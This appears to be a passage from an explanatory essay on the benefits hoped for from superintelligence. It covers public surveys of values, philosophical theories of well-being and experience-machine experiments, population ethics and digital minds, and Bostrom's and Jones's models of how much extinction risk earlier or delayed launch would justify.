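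Respondents cared more about work. By 66% to 23%, they preferred keeping jobs meaningful and secure to leaving the outcome to the market. The question didn't offer the option of a good life without a job, so someone who would gladly stop working if they kept their full salary would probably have chosen to protect jobs.

### The same word for different wishes

People who name the same value may want different things. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) studied 1,500 people in 75 countries who had written a few sentences about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of them mentioned, at 49%. When people explained what they meant, some wanted sourced claims and some wanted expert opinion. Others wanted the AI to present every side, or to state unpopular views without "political correctness". A model that always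 followed expert consensus would satisfy the people who wanted expert opinion but annoy those who wanted unpopular views.

People openly disagreed on other matters, such as whether AI should seem human. About 15% mentioned this, and of these, 57% wanted AI to seem human and 33% did not. One person wanted to "feel like talking to a real person", while others found the idea creepy or feared that AI would replace human relationships. Averaging these wishes would produce a moderately human AI that might please neither group.

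Some of the variety may come from how the researchers read the answers. Two people who independently sorted a sample of the answers agreed only moderately about which values each one expressed. The respondents were also English-speaking online workers, and they wrote about 40 words each, so their answers show what came to mind first. Few people mentioned any one value, but the others wouldn't necessarily reject it.

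The study concerns chatbots, but the same problem affects popular hopes for a Singularity. Nearly everyone wants AI to cure disease, but the poll on superhuman AI suggests that many of them don't count ageing as a disease. Some deaf people don't regard deafness as a disease. "Abundance" could mean a secure home to one person and a private island to another.

Demographic groups are a poor guide to these differences. Benjamin and his colleagues found that what people value varies much more within groups of the same age, sex or income than between them. Culture also had only a small effect in Hornsey's surveys. A government that tried to give the old, the young or the Japanese what they want as a group would get it wrong for many of them.

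### Choosing without having tried

People are bad at imagining lives they haven't led. In 2005, the psychologist Jason Riis and his colleagues prompted kidney patients on dialysis and healthy people to record their moods at random moments for a week. The two groups' moods were about equally good, although healthy people expected dialysis to make them much more miserable. People's guesses about being healthy at 300 or growing up in a country without jobs are likely to be worse, because nobody has lived those lives, whereas doctors and patients have known dialysis for decades.

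The British philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that if almost everyone who has experienced two pleasures prefers one of them, that one is better. A society could partly apply this test by letting volunteers try long lives or years without work before anyone else had to decide. The test would help much less with enlarged minds, because volunteers who reported back would no longer have the minds that made the original choice.

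Even with experience, some people wouldn't choose whatever felt best. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues gave people pairs of imaginary options and asked which they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. The two answers usually matched, but sense of purpose, control over their lives, family happiness and social status also helped explain people's choices, even after the researchers accounted for expected happiness. Philosophers have explored a more extreme version of this choice in a thought experiment about a machine that offers perfect simulated experiences.

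A person's wishes, even well-informed ones, have less authority over other people's lives than over their own. A woman who wants to die at 90 can do so in a world where her neighbours live to 500, and her wish gives her no right to stop them. But someone who wants there to be no superintelligence can't get what they want if anyone else builds one. Voting is a natural way to settle such conflicts, though a majority can be wrong or treat a minority badly.

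Many of the people with most to gain or lose are also missing from the polls. Online surveys reach few of the world's poorest people, for whom clean water may matter more than any of the 17 hopes on Anthropic's list. Young children, animals and people who don't exist yet can't answer at all. And if some things are good for people whether or not they want them, even a perfect survey of everyone's wishes wouldn't show which future is best.

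## How theories of a good life rank the benefits

Philosophers use the term well-being for whatever is ultimately good for a person, and they usually sort theories of it into three groups, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to hedonism, well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain and nothing else. According to desire theories, it is getting what one wants. According to objective list theories, certain things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, make a person's life better even if they bring no pleasure and the person doesn't want them.

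In ordinary life, the theories mostly agree about which lives are good. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020), someone who is happy, successful, wise and loved has a good life on every plausible theory. Advanced AI could provide some of these goods without the others, for example by giving people intense pleasure while they do nothing.

### Three futures for one person

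Suppose Nadia is 40, will live for another 50 years, and can choose between three futures that cost the same. In Bliss, a safe device stimulates her brain to keep her blissful. She does very little and never gets bored. In Wishes, she is fully informed and gets everything she wants. She wants her children to do well, a house by the sea and the survival of a rare orchid, and machines arrange all three without effort from her. In Projects, she runs a theatre with old friends. The work is hard, about a third of the plays fail, and she never gets the house by the sea.

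A hedonist can rank the futures by adding up how Nadia feels. Suppose her mood, on a scale from −10 to +10, averages 9 in Bliss, 5 in Wishes and 4 in Projects. Over 50 years, the totals are 450, 250 and 200. A desire theorist needs to know which of her wishes come true, and an objective list theorist needs to know what she does and whom she does it with.

| Theory | Order of the futures | Benefits of a Singularity that come first |
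|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Bliss, Wishes, Projects | Relief from pain and mental illness, then better moods, then more years in which to enjoy them |
| Desire theory | Wishes, Projects, Bliss | Whatever the person wants when informed, with abundance as an all-purpose means |
| Objective list theory | Projects, Wishes, Bliss | Health, understanding, and free time for friends and achievement |

The desire theorist's order is specific to Nadia. If she knew all the facts about the device and wanted it more than anything else, Bliss would be best for her. The order in the last row depends on how much weight each item on the list gets. Most lists include pleasure, and enough weight on it would put Bliss first.

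The choice of theory affects how one reads the evidence on money and work. Mood surveys roughly measure what hedonists care about, while life satisfaction surveys, in which people judge their lives as a whole, are closer to a desire theory. Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that treating life satisfaction as well-being means counting only people's desires about their lives as a whole. A high income raises life satisfaction more than mood, so abundance should rank higher for someone who equates well-being with life satisfaction than for a hedonist. A hedonist also has less reason to worry about a world without jobs, since unemployment hurt Germans' life satisfaction much more than their daily mood.

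### Hedonism and the experience machine

The best argument for hedonism is that it is hard to see how anything could benefit or harm people who never feel its effects. If a friend secretly betrays Nadia and it never affects her experience, a hedonist will say the betrayal hasn't made her life worse.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the standard reply in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could make people feel they were writing a great novel or making a friend, while they were really floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They wouldn't know they were on the machine. Nozick thought that plugging in for life would be a mistake, because people want to do things and not just to have the experience of doing them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

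1. If hedonism is true, a person is better off on the machine than in an ordinary life with less pleasure.
2. Even when they ignore their duties to others and assume that the machine works perfectly, most reasonable people prefer reality.
3. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation for so many people valuing reality in this way is that it really is good for them.
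5. Something other than pleasure is therefore good for people, and hedonism is false.

The fourth step is open to doubt even if the first three are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* observes that most people value wealth, but that it doesn't follow that anyone who doesn't is mistaken. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) explain in *Freebie Problem* that the experiments challenge the second and third steps.

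Most philosophers side with Nozick. In a 2020 survey reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023), 77% said they wouldn't enter the experience machine and 13% said they would. The question didn't tell them to set aside their obligations to their families, so some may have refused out of duty.

### What the experiments found

In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested the third step by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine that their whole lives had taken place on a machine, and that they could now unplug. If people value reality for its own sake, most of them should want to leave. But 87% chose to stay when real life meant a maximum-security prison, and 50% did when it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people prefer the life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. In *Reality Doesn't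 Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds that a dislike of risk may also put people off the machine.

The Monaco result is more useful, because people who stay on a machine to avoid prison may just prefer pleasure to misery. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites only the prison figure, which makes the bias look larger than it is. De Brigard had only 24 students for each version, so the true Monaco figure could easily be 20 points higher or lower. Leaving the machine would also have meant losing everyone they knew.

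Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias in both directions. When he gave students Nozick's original story, 66 of 79 (84%) chose reality. He then asked other students to choose for a stranger who, without knowing it, had spent half his life on a machine and half in reality, and had been far happier on the machine. Of these students, 55% thought the stranger should choose the machine.

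In *Experience Machine Experiments*, the slides for a later talk, Weijers (2018) broke this change into parts. Rewriting the story to remove distractions raised support for the machine by 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger added 12, and giving the stranger a history both in the machine and in reality added 12 more. Only the last change is purely about the status quo, but choosing for a stranger may also reduce status quo bias, since people probably feel less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own. On these figures, status quo bias explains between 12 and 24 points. Subtracting 24 points from the original 84% who chose reality would still leave a majority of 60%.

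About a third of those who refused the machine in Weijers's test of Nozick's story gave reasons that the story rules out, such as a fear that the machine would break down. Philosophers make the same mistake, and one in a 2018 study by Guido Löhr refused because "I cannot ignore my husband and son." But if we exclude such refusals from Weijers's test, about 44 of the remaining 57 students still chose reality.

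People seem to value reality in large part because other people are in it. In experiments Weijers presented in 2018, 42% of 140 Americans thought they should accept a place on an experience machine. When he told another 101 that their families and friends had all moved to machines of their own, 68% thought so. This weakens the claim that people value reality for its own sake, but it doesn't help hedonists much. The machine offered improved versions of everyone's friends, and a hedonist can't explain why real friends would be better for someone who couldn't tell the difference.

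Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that the Boris experiment can't support hedonism, since people who value both pleasure and reality might still choose the machine for him if it made him much happier. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose reality. But in this version, choosing reality doesn't mean giving up any pleasure, so even someone who is 99% sure of hedonism should choose it in case reality matters. The result shows that people think reality may have some value, but not how much pleasure they would give up for it.

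In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel wonderful but leaves them in the real world. Support rose from 29% to 53%. Pearce's plan to raise everyone's mood is much more like the pill, so people who reject the machine could consistently accept his plan.

These experiments show that Nozick's argument isn't the simple refutation of hedonism that many textbooks describe. Still, hedonists claim that only pleasure matters, and about 45% of the students thought Boris should give up a vastly more enjoyable life for a real one. Status quo bias doesn't explain their answer well, because Boris had lived both ways.

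### Pleasure and nothing else

The experience machine at least lets its users believe they are living a full life. Direct stimulation of the brain could produce pleasure alone, without even the illusion of writing novels or having friends. Nadia's device in Bliss works this way. It is the hardest case for hedonists because they have to say that she would lose nothing of value by using it.

In 2021, the philosopher Kimberly Inglis asked people at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that provides a constant, heroin-like high. Only 5.3% called it a good future to aim for. Some of the rest may have imagined getting bored, which the machine would prevent. Others may have been thinking about what is morally right for the whole world rather than what is good for each person in it.

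The best hedonist reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, is that such reactions are useful even if they are wrong. People who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it than people who lose themselves in a game or a book, so people are happier if they believe that these activities matter in themselves. This explains well why the device repels people today. But with the device, pursuing pleasure directly would be the most effective way to get it, so the belief would no longer be useful and a consistent hedonist has to advise Nadia to choose Bliss.

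Hedonism also has the odd implication that an extremely long, dull life can be better than a short, happy one. The philosopher Roger Crisp imagined a soul choosing between 80 years as a human and a much longer life as an oyster that feels only very faint pleasure. If the human life averages 5 units of pleasure a year, it contains 400 in total. An oyster with 0.0001 units a year would exceed that total after four million years. Many people would refuse the oyster's life however long it lasted. Mill tried to avoid this result by arguing that some pleasures are better in quality than others. Critics reply that if these pleasures are better because they are noble, and not because they are more pleasant, then pleasantness isn't all that counts.

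### Wishes that someone has manufactured

Desire theorists can easily explain why Nadia might refuse the machine. She wants the orchid to survive, and that desire is satisfied only if it does, whether or not she ever finds out. The strongest argument for their view is that what is good for a person has to connect with what that person cares about. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls this the "resonance requirement" and credits it to the philosopher Peter Railton. If Nadia would never care about theatre, it seems strange to insist that running a theatre is good for her.

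The standard objection to desire theories is that wanting something doesn't make it good. People want friends because friendship is already good, as Aristotle would have said.

Desire theorists also have to decide which desires count. Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, and anyone who doesn't take it suffers severely. An addict could satisfy thousands of strong desires this way, yet few people would say that the addiction improved their life. Giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole solves this problem, since most people don't want to be addicts. But these desires can also rest on ignorance. A monk who grew up in a monastery may want to stay only because he doesn't know what life outside is like. Many theorists therefore count only the desires a person would still have if fully informed, which is why Nadia's wishes had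 to be informed. This requirement still doesn't rule out the desire in a case made famous by John Rawls, in which a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns.

Technology that can edit brains would create a harder problem, because it could satisfy desires by changing them. Nadia wants an expensive house by the sea, but a machine could make her want the flat she already has instead. All her desires would then be satisfied at almost no cost. Plant describes a similar problem, which he calls "automaximisation". If people decide for themselves what a successful life is, they could make their lives perfect by wanting only something trivial, such as having hair.

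If a desire theorist counted only the desires Nadia had before the edit, a child who grows up to love the piano would gain nothing from satisfying that love, because it didn't exist when her lessons began. *AI Wellbeing* quotes another reply, which distinguishes merely being driven to get something from finding it genuinely appealing. That distinction rules out the desire of Parfit's addict, but a skilful enough edit would make the flat genuinely appealing to Nadia.

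A better answer is to discount desires that someone else implanted without the person's consent. This would still allow a Buddhist to spend years learning to want less. But well-being would then depend partly on where a desire came from, not only on whether it is satisfied.

### Goods that people need not want

Objective list theorists have a simple explanation of both hard cases, which is that neither Nadia's device nor counting grass provides friendship, knowledge or achievement. Their view also fits the common belief that life is too complicated for only one thing to matter.

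Critics ask what qualifies an item for the list. Perfectionists answer that some things are good for people because they develop human nature, much as certain conditions make a cactus flourish. But this answer helps less if people can redesign their own nature, because someone could remove their need for company and then claim to be flourishing alone.

Another common objection is that the theory is elitist, because it implies that things can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. Some philosophers therefore prefer a hybrid view, on which friendship or achievement improves a life only if the person enjoys or wants it. Projects would then be best for Nadia if she loved the theatre, but not if she hated it.

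People who aren't philosophers seem to mix the theories too. In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues asked people how well life had gone for a painter called Richard, varying how happy he was, whether he had wanted to be a painter, and how successful he became. All three affected the answers, happiness especially strongly. This partly supports hedonists, though not their claim that nothing else matters.

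Someone can believe that Projects is best for Nadia without believing that anyone should force it on her. They can include freedom to run one's own life on the list, and even if they don't, they can think that people have a right to choose badly. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Positive Alignment* of how AI should help people flourish. A user could ask an AI system to hold her to her long-term goals, but the system shouldn't choose them for her.

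### Values, tastes and circumstances

People can agree about what makes a life good and still rank the benefits differently. Suppose two hedonists are choosing between a cure for arthritis and a treatment that raises anyone's mood by 1 point for 30 years. The first has severe arthritis, and the cure would raise her mood from −2 to +5 for 30 years, a gain of 210. The second is healthy but has a 10% chance of developing the same illness, so the cure is worth about 21 to him. The mood treatment is worth 30 to each of them. Both are right to rank the two differently, because the cure is worth more than the mood treatment to her and less to him.

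Tastes can have the same effect. Two people who both value achievement may want different things from a future without jobs, because one loves the theatre and the other loves football.

To tell these cases apart, we can ask both people to rank the futures for Nadia, given the same facts about her health, her likes and what would happen to her in each. If they now agree, they differed only in taste or circumstance. If one still recommends Bliss and the other recommends Projects, they disagree about what is good for a person.

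People's answers to the experience machine thought experiment may partly reflect their tastes and circumstances. Weijers found that people who were interested in virtual reality, or who had felt depressed in the past week, were more likely to accept a place on the machine. He checked many traits, so some of these links may be due to chance. But it makes sense for someone whose real life is miserable to accept, even if they think reality has value.

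Many of the differences between groups in surveys, such as older people's greater interest in better health, may also come from circumstances. Curing disease would remove much of that disagreement, but a hedonist and an objective list theorist would still disagree about Nadia even if both of them were perfectly healthy.

Nearly all of these arguments assume that one theory is true of everyone, but a few philosophers think different theories may apply to children and adults. If they are right, a day of pure pleasure might give a baby everything she needs but would leave something out of her mother's life.

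## Present people, future people and how much risk the benefits justify

Someone who knows what makes a life good still has to decide whose lives count. A cure for ageing would mainly help people who are alive when it arrives, while settling other planets would mainly benefit people who don't exist yet. How much risk of extinction someone should accept for a Singularity depends partly on how much weight they give to those possible people.

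### Whose lives count

A person-affecting view holds that an outcome is better only if it is better for particular people, here those who already exist. An impersonal view also counts possible future lives, whoever would live them. Suppose a couple would be equally content with or without a child, and any child they had would be happy. Having the child makes the world better on the impersonal view, but neither better nor worse on the person-affecting view, because nobody misses out if the child is never born.

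In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the person-affecting view as "in favour of making people happy but indifferent about making happy people" (quoted in Plant (2023), *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*). MacAskill's book defends longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Plant replies that a stranger on the other side of the world exists whatever we do, whereas nearly everyone in the far future is hypothetical. He finds it hard to see how anyone could harm a person who never exists, just as no one could harm a fictional character like James Bond.

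The main objection to this view comes from cases like climate change. Policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so a century after a government cuts emissions, almost everyone alive will be someone who would not otherwise have been born. If the government had done nothing, different people would be living on a hotter planet. None of them could say that the decision had made their lives worse, because without it they would not exist. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, conclude that a strict person-affecting view gives people no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. They expect most people to reject the strict view for this reason, though a weaker version, which gives existing people extra weight, avoids the problem.

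The best-known impersonal view, the total view, ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being. It therefore ranks a world of two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at one unit of well-being each, above a world of ten billion people with 100 units each, because the first total is two trillion and the second is one trillion. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. MacAskill and 28 other philosophers signed a statement that leading to this conclusion is not a decisive reason to reject a theory, but Plant notes that many philosophers still consider the total view a non-starter.

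Some people combine the two views. They see no duty to create happy lives but a strong duty not to create miserable ones, which fits well with giving priority to suffering.

### Digital minds

Future people may include digital minds, which would run on computers instead of brains. Nobody knows whether such minds could be conscious. They could quickly outnumber humans, because copying software is much faster than raising a child. If their interests matter, most of the people whose interests count could then be digital.

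Shulman and Bostrom argue that some digital minds would be "super-beneficiaries", able to get far more well-being than a human from the same resources. They could need little energy. If the energy that supports one person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life. On fast enough hardware, a humanlike mind might also live through thousands of years in one calendar year. Evolution limited human pleasure through hunger, boredom and tolerance, but a designer of digital minds could leave those limits out.

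Other routes depend on the theory of well-being. On a simple desire theory, a mind whose only wish was that at least fourteen stars exist would have everything it wanted while using almost no resources. That looks more like a problem for the theory than a reason to build such minds. On an objective list theory, digital minds could keep up more friendships than any human and pursue projects for centuries without losing interest.

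*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes the argument for blurring the difference between one mind that benefits enormously and many minds that together benefit a lot. The claim about many minds is much safer, because someone can doubt that any being could be a million times happier than a human and still accept that a million happy minds contain more happiness than one.

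On the total view, failing to create digital minds like these would waste most of the future's potential value. On a person-affecting view, there is no reason to create them, and a reason not to if they would compete with humans for resources. But once they exist, their interests count on both views. A government that paid every citizen the same basic income would soon run out of money if some of its citizens were digital minds that could copy themselves in seconds.

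### Why counting future people favours safety

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives are lost while humanity waits to settle space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. He estimated that each star could power 10^42 computer operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes at most 10^17. That is enough for 10^25 minds per star, or 10^38 in total. If each mind lived for a century, about 10^29 lives would be lost with every second of delay. Even if every star supported only ten billion biological humans, the loss would exceed ten trillion lives a second.

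Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly, although the argument seems to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use them for one billion years, a delay of 10 million years would waste 1% of the time available. A one-percentage-point risk of never settling space has the same expected loss. Someone who wants to maximize total well-being should therefore accept very long delays to make extinction even slightly less likely.

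The argument favours patience, but not giving up the technology for good, which would lose nearly everything. It also requires future well-being to count almost as much as present well-being. If people discounted the future by a constant 1% a year, reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of one year instead of 10 million years. Most utilitarians reject such discounting because they see no reason why pain should matter less because it happens later.

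Another complication is that the 2003 paper counts the loss of all intelligent life that originated on Earth, which would include AI. If an AI killed every human and then filled the galaxies with happy digital minds, the astronomical total would hardly change. Bostrom's calculation therefore supports caution about AI only if an AI that killed every human would probably create little of value. Many effective altruists, who try to find the best ways to help others, think AI calls for special caution, and *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces their position to the 2003 paper.

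### Why counting only present people favours speed

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks what would be best for people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, because about 170,000 people already die every day. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this focus on the living very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. But in 2003 Bostrom wrote that someone with a person-affecting view should emphasise speed, because people alive today can enjoy the benefits only if they live long enough to see them.

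The simplest version of the 2026 model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person can expect another 40 years of life. If it goes well, they can expect 1,400, the figure for people who keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

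which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the condition becomes (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit falls to 33%. Bostrom also counts quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are years weighted by how good they are to live. If every year after the launch were twice as good as a year now, the two limits would rise to about 99% and 67%.

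Many people object that no sane person would accept a 97% chance of death. Bostrom agrees that few people would toss a coin that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once. He therefore tests a concave function, in which each extra QALY is worth less than the one before. A typical estimate from health economics is that the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.74. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin toss, since doubling a life would make it only about 1.67 times as valuable. But applying the same function to the simple choice lowers the limits only to 93% and 26%.

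That estimate comes from research on current human lifespans, so it is a poor guide to how people would value the thirteenth century of their lives. The limit is lower for people who feel little connection to their distant future selves. Suppose their concern for their own future halves with every century, as in the earlier example. The 1,400 years then count as about 131 years and the 40 years as about 31, so the limit is 76%.

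### How long to wait

People could also launch superintelligence later, after making it safer. In Bostrom's waiting model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage every year, but some people die before the launch. It is worth waiting until the risk falls to

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk falls. At that point, the deaths from another year's delay cancel out the gain in safety. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and P is about 19%. Starting from a risk of 50%, it would take 9.4 years to get there.

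| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast progress on safety makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow progress usually makes it pointless. The longest waits come in between.

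Bostrom then adds more realistic preferences. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years without them. Discounting future years by 3% a year lengthens it to 11.3, because the distant centuries that a successful launch would add count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait shrinks to 6.7 years. If each additional QALY also counts for less than the one before, it rises to 8.4. These changes matter much less than the starting risk and the speed of safety research.

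The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. A constant death rate of 1/40 implies more than 200 million deaths a year, but the actual number is about 62 million. The average person has about 40 years left, but most of the deaths come towards the end of that period. With a death rate of 1% a year, the optimal delay under the basic formula would be about 17 years in the same case instead of 9.4.

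In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers can test the actual system instead of weaker ones. His resulting advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is that developers reach the necessary capability quickly, then usually pause for a few months or years before using it widely. He warns that a badly managed pause could backfire. For example, if governments exempted military projects, development might move to places with less outside scrutiny.

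The best launch date also varies from person to person. By the mortality formula used earlier for rich countries, an 80-year-old has about a 5% chance of dying within a year and a 30-year-old has a 0.07% chance. If a year's delay would make the launch one percentage point safer, the 30-year-old should want to wait and the 80-year-old should not, even if they have the same values. People who are sick or whose lives are going badly also have more reason to want an early launch.

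If society gives extra weight to the worst off, as prioritarians recommend, the best date moves earlier. It would move later if a life were complete at about 70, so that further years added little. Bostrom rejects that idea and cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

### One delay, two answers

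Suppose that delaying superintelligence by ten years would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and that a successful launch would end ageing. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during the delay, or about 7.5% of everyone now alive. The lower extinction risk would prevent about 82 million deaths on average. Someone who counts only present people should therefore launch now, since more than seven times as many people would die during the delay as it would be expected to save.

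Someone who also counts possible future people should wait. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years, and the delay here is only ten years. The 620 million deaths still matter on this view, but they are a tiny number compared with the lives that might follow.

The person-affecting answer depends heavily on the cure for ageing. Without it, most of the 620 million would die soon anyway, and a delay would mainly deprive people of ten years of better living. The extra percentage point of risk would reduce the average person's expected remaining life of 40 years by 0.4 years. Launching now would still be right if it made life at least 4% better during the decade, but the choice would be close if the improvement were small.

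People can therefore agree that superintelligence will bring every benefit on the list, and agree about how dangerous it is, but still disagree about whether to hurry.

### When the gain is income

Bostrom's model compares years of life that could be lost with years that could be gained. Material abundance is harder to weigh against extinction, because extra income loses value as people get richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, final version 2024), Jones examined how much risk faster growth would justify.

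In his simplest example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction every year. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. The extinction risk in the first year is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption (1% × 6), while growth adds 10%. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. When it is worth ten times a year's consumption, the loss equals the gain, and they should stop using the AI.

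When they reach that point depends on utility curvature. If the curvature is 1, they should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer with a one-in-three risk of extinction. If it is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the AI were twice as dangerous, they should never start, because the first year's risk would be as bad as losing 12% of consumption, and the gain would be only 10%.

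Poor people have more reason to accept the risk. With a curvature of 2, a person who consumes half the American average would value a year of life at only two and a half times their consumption. They should accept a risk of up to 4% a year for the same growth, compared with less than 1.7% for the average American.

Jones's fuller model treats extinction as a one-time risk at launch. Without AI, the economy grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. AI either raises growth to 10% or makes income unlimited immediately, and it may also double lifespans. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting. The row for a curvature of 1.26 applies Jones's formula to the estimate by Layard, Mayraz and Nickell.

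| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited income | Unlimited income and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 1.26 | 17% | 40% | 31% | 48% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

At a curvature of 2 or 3, even unlimited income justifies only a small risk, because it can't raise a person's well-being above a fixed ceiling. A longer life avoids this limit by adding years at whatever level of well-being a person has reached. Anyone with these preferences who would accept a one-in-four risk for the benefits of AI must be counting on longer lives much more than on wealth.

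Jones also tried giving much more weight to the future. If AI brings unlimited income but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls to 3% at a curvature of 2 and 1% at a curvature of 3. If it does lengthen lives, the acceptable risk rises above 90%. This seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste* because the two papers compare different choices. A society that refuses the AI in Jones's model gives up longer lives for every future generation, while one that waits in *Astronomical Waste* gets the same benefits later. Jones accepts that delay may be better if it makes AI safer, so his result supports taking a large risk only if nobody can reduce it by waiting.

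### Children, survival and consent

Most people also care about others. Bostrom considers an old woman who might want a later launch for the sake of her grandchild, who has decades to live without superintelligence. But younger people with ageing parents might want an earlier one, and he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. Haggstrom replies that this covers only people alive today, whereas he also cares about future generations. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that people can partly protect themselves against their own death by having children, but not against extinction, which would kill their children too.

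Even a modest concern for humanity's survival changes the result. Suppose a person values it as much as S extra years of their own life. Launching now is then worthwhile only if

(1 − x) × (1,400 + S) > 40 + S

The highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 49% if S is 1,400, and to 12% if S is 10,000. A person can therefore reject Bostrom's gamble without being a longtermist or caring equally about everyone who might ever live.

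Jones notes another limitation of his model, which is that it treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is worse, and he accepts that treating it as worse could lower the acceptable risk. Bostrom's model makes the same assumption. It implies that killing 97% of people at random would be about as good as doing nothing if each survivor could expect to live another 1,400 years.

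Haggstrom's other main objection is that people who want no part in superintelligence can't refuse its launch the way a heart patient can refuse surgery. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A vote would probably fail in the United States today, since most Americans polled by the Future of Life Institute wanted superhuman AI delayed until there is evidence of its safety, or never built.

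Bostrom's 2026 paper doesn't discuss consent, but two of its points suggest a reply. He writes that people may misunderstand their own interests, and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, since nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives. A defender could add that people with terminal illnesses haven't consented to a delay either. The objection remains, because most people think killing someone without consent is worse than failing to save them. A surgeon can't operate on a patient who refuses, even if the operation is likely to help. Haggstrom describes overriding people's wishes about superintelligence as paternalism.

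### Whether narrower AI would be enough

Much of the case for taking risks disappears if less powerful AI could provide the same benefits. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* argues that an AI useful for problems such as poverty or climate change would have to work on human problems in reasonable time and with limited resources, but would not need the greatest possible intelligence in every respect. The paper's doubt that systems like today's can come close to human abilities looks dated after AI's progress in mathematics and science, but its point about which abilities people need is still a good one. For example, the AI that helps radiologists find breast cancer doesn't have to be good at politics or military planning.

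In Bostrom's model, the highest acceptable risk from superintelligence depends on how much narrower AI could extend people's lives. If narrower AI could raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 100, the limit would fall only from 97% to 93%. If it could provide 700 years, the limit would be 50%, and if it could provide all 1,400 years expected from superintelligence, longer life would be no reason to take any risk.

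Narrower AI could also make waiting much less dangerous. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, within five years and without superintelligence, medicine will slow age-related decline by 90%. They could then spend 50 years making superintelligence safer, with less risk of dying in that time than they now face in ten years. He doubts this will happen soon, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people.

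That is a fair reason to expect slow progress from narrower AI, but superintelligence would face many of the same delays. He leaves them out of his model and assumes people get the full 1,400 years from launch day. If a superintelligent system designed a cure for ageing tomorrow, doctors would still have to test whether it was safe, and many people would die while they waited.

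## Whether one future can serve people with different values

Everyone has to share one launch date for superintelligence, but they might still be able to live in different ways afterwards. The hopeful argument is that people with different values clash mainly because they share laws and scarce land and money. With enough wealth and space, Nadia could run her theatre in one town, people who prefer permanent bliss could live in another, and a religious order could keep away from both, without any of them having to agree on what makes a life good.

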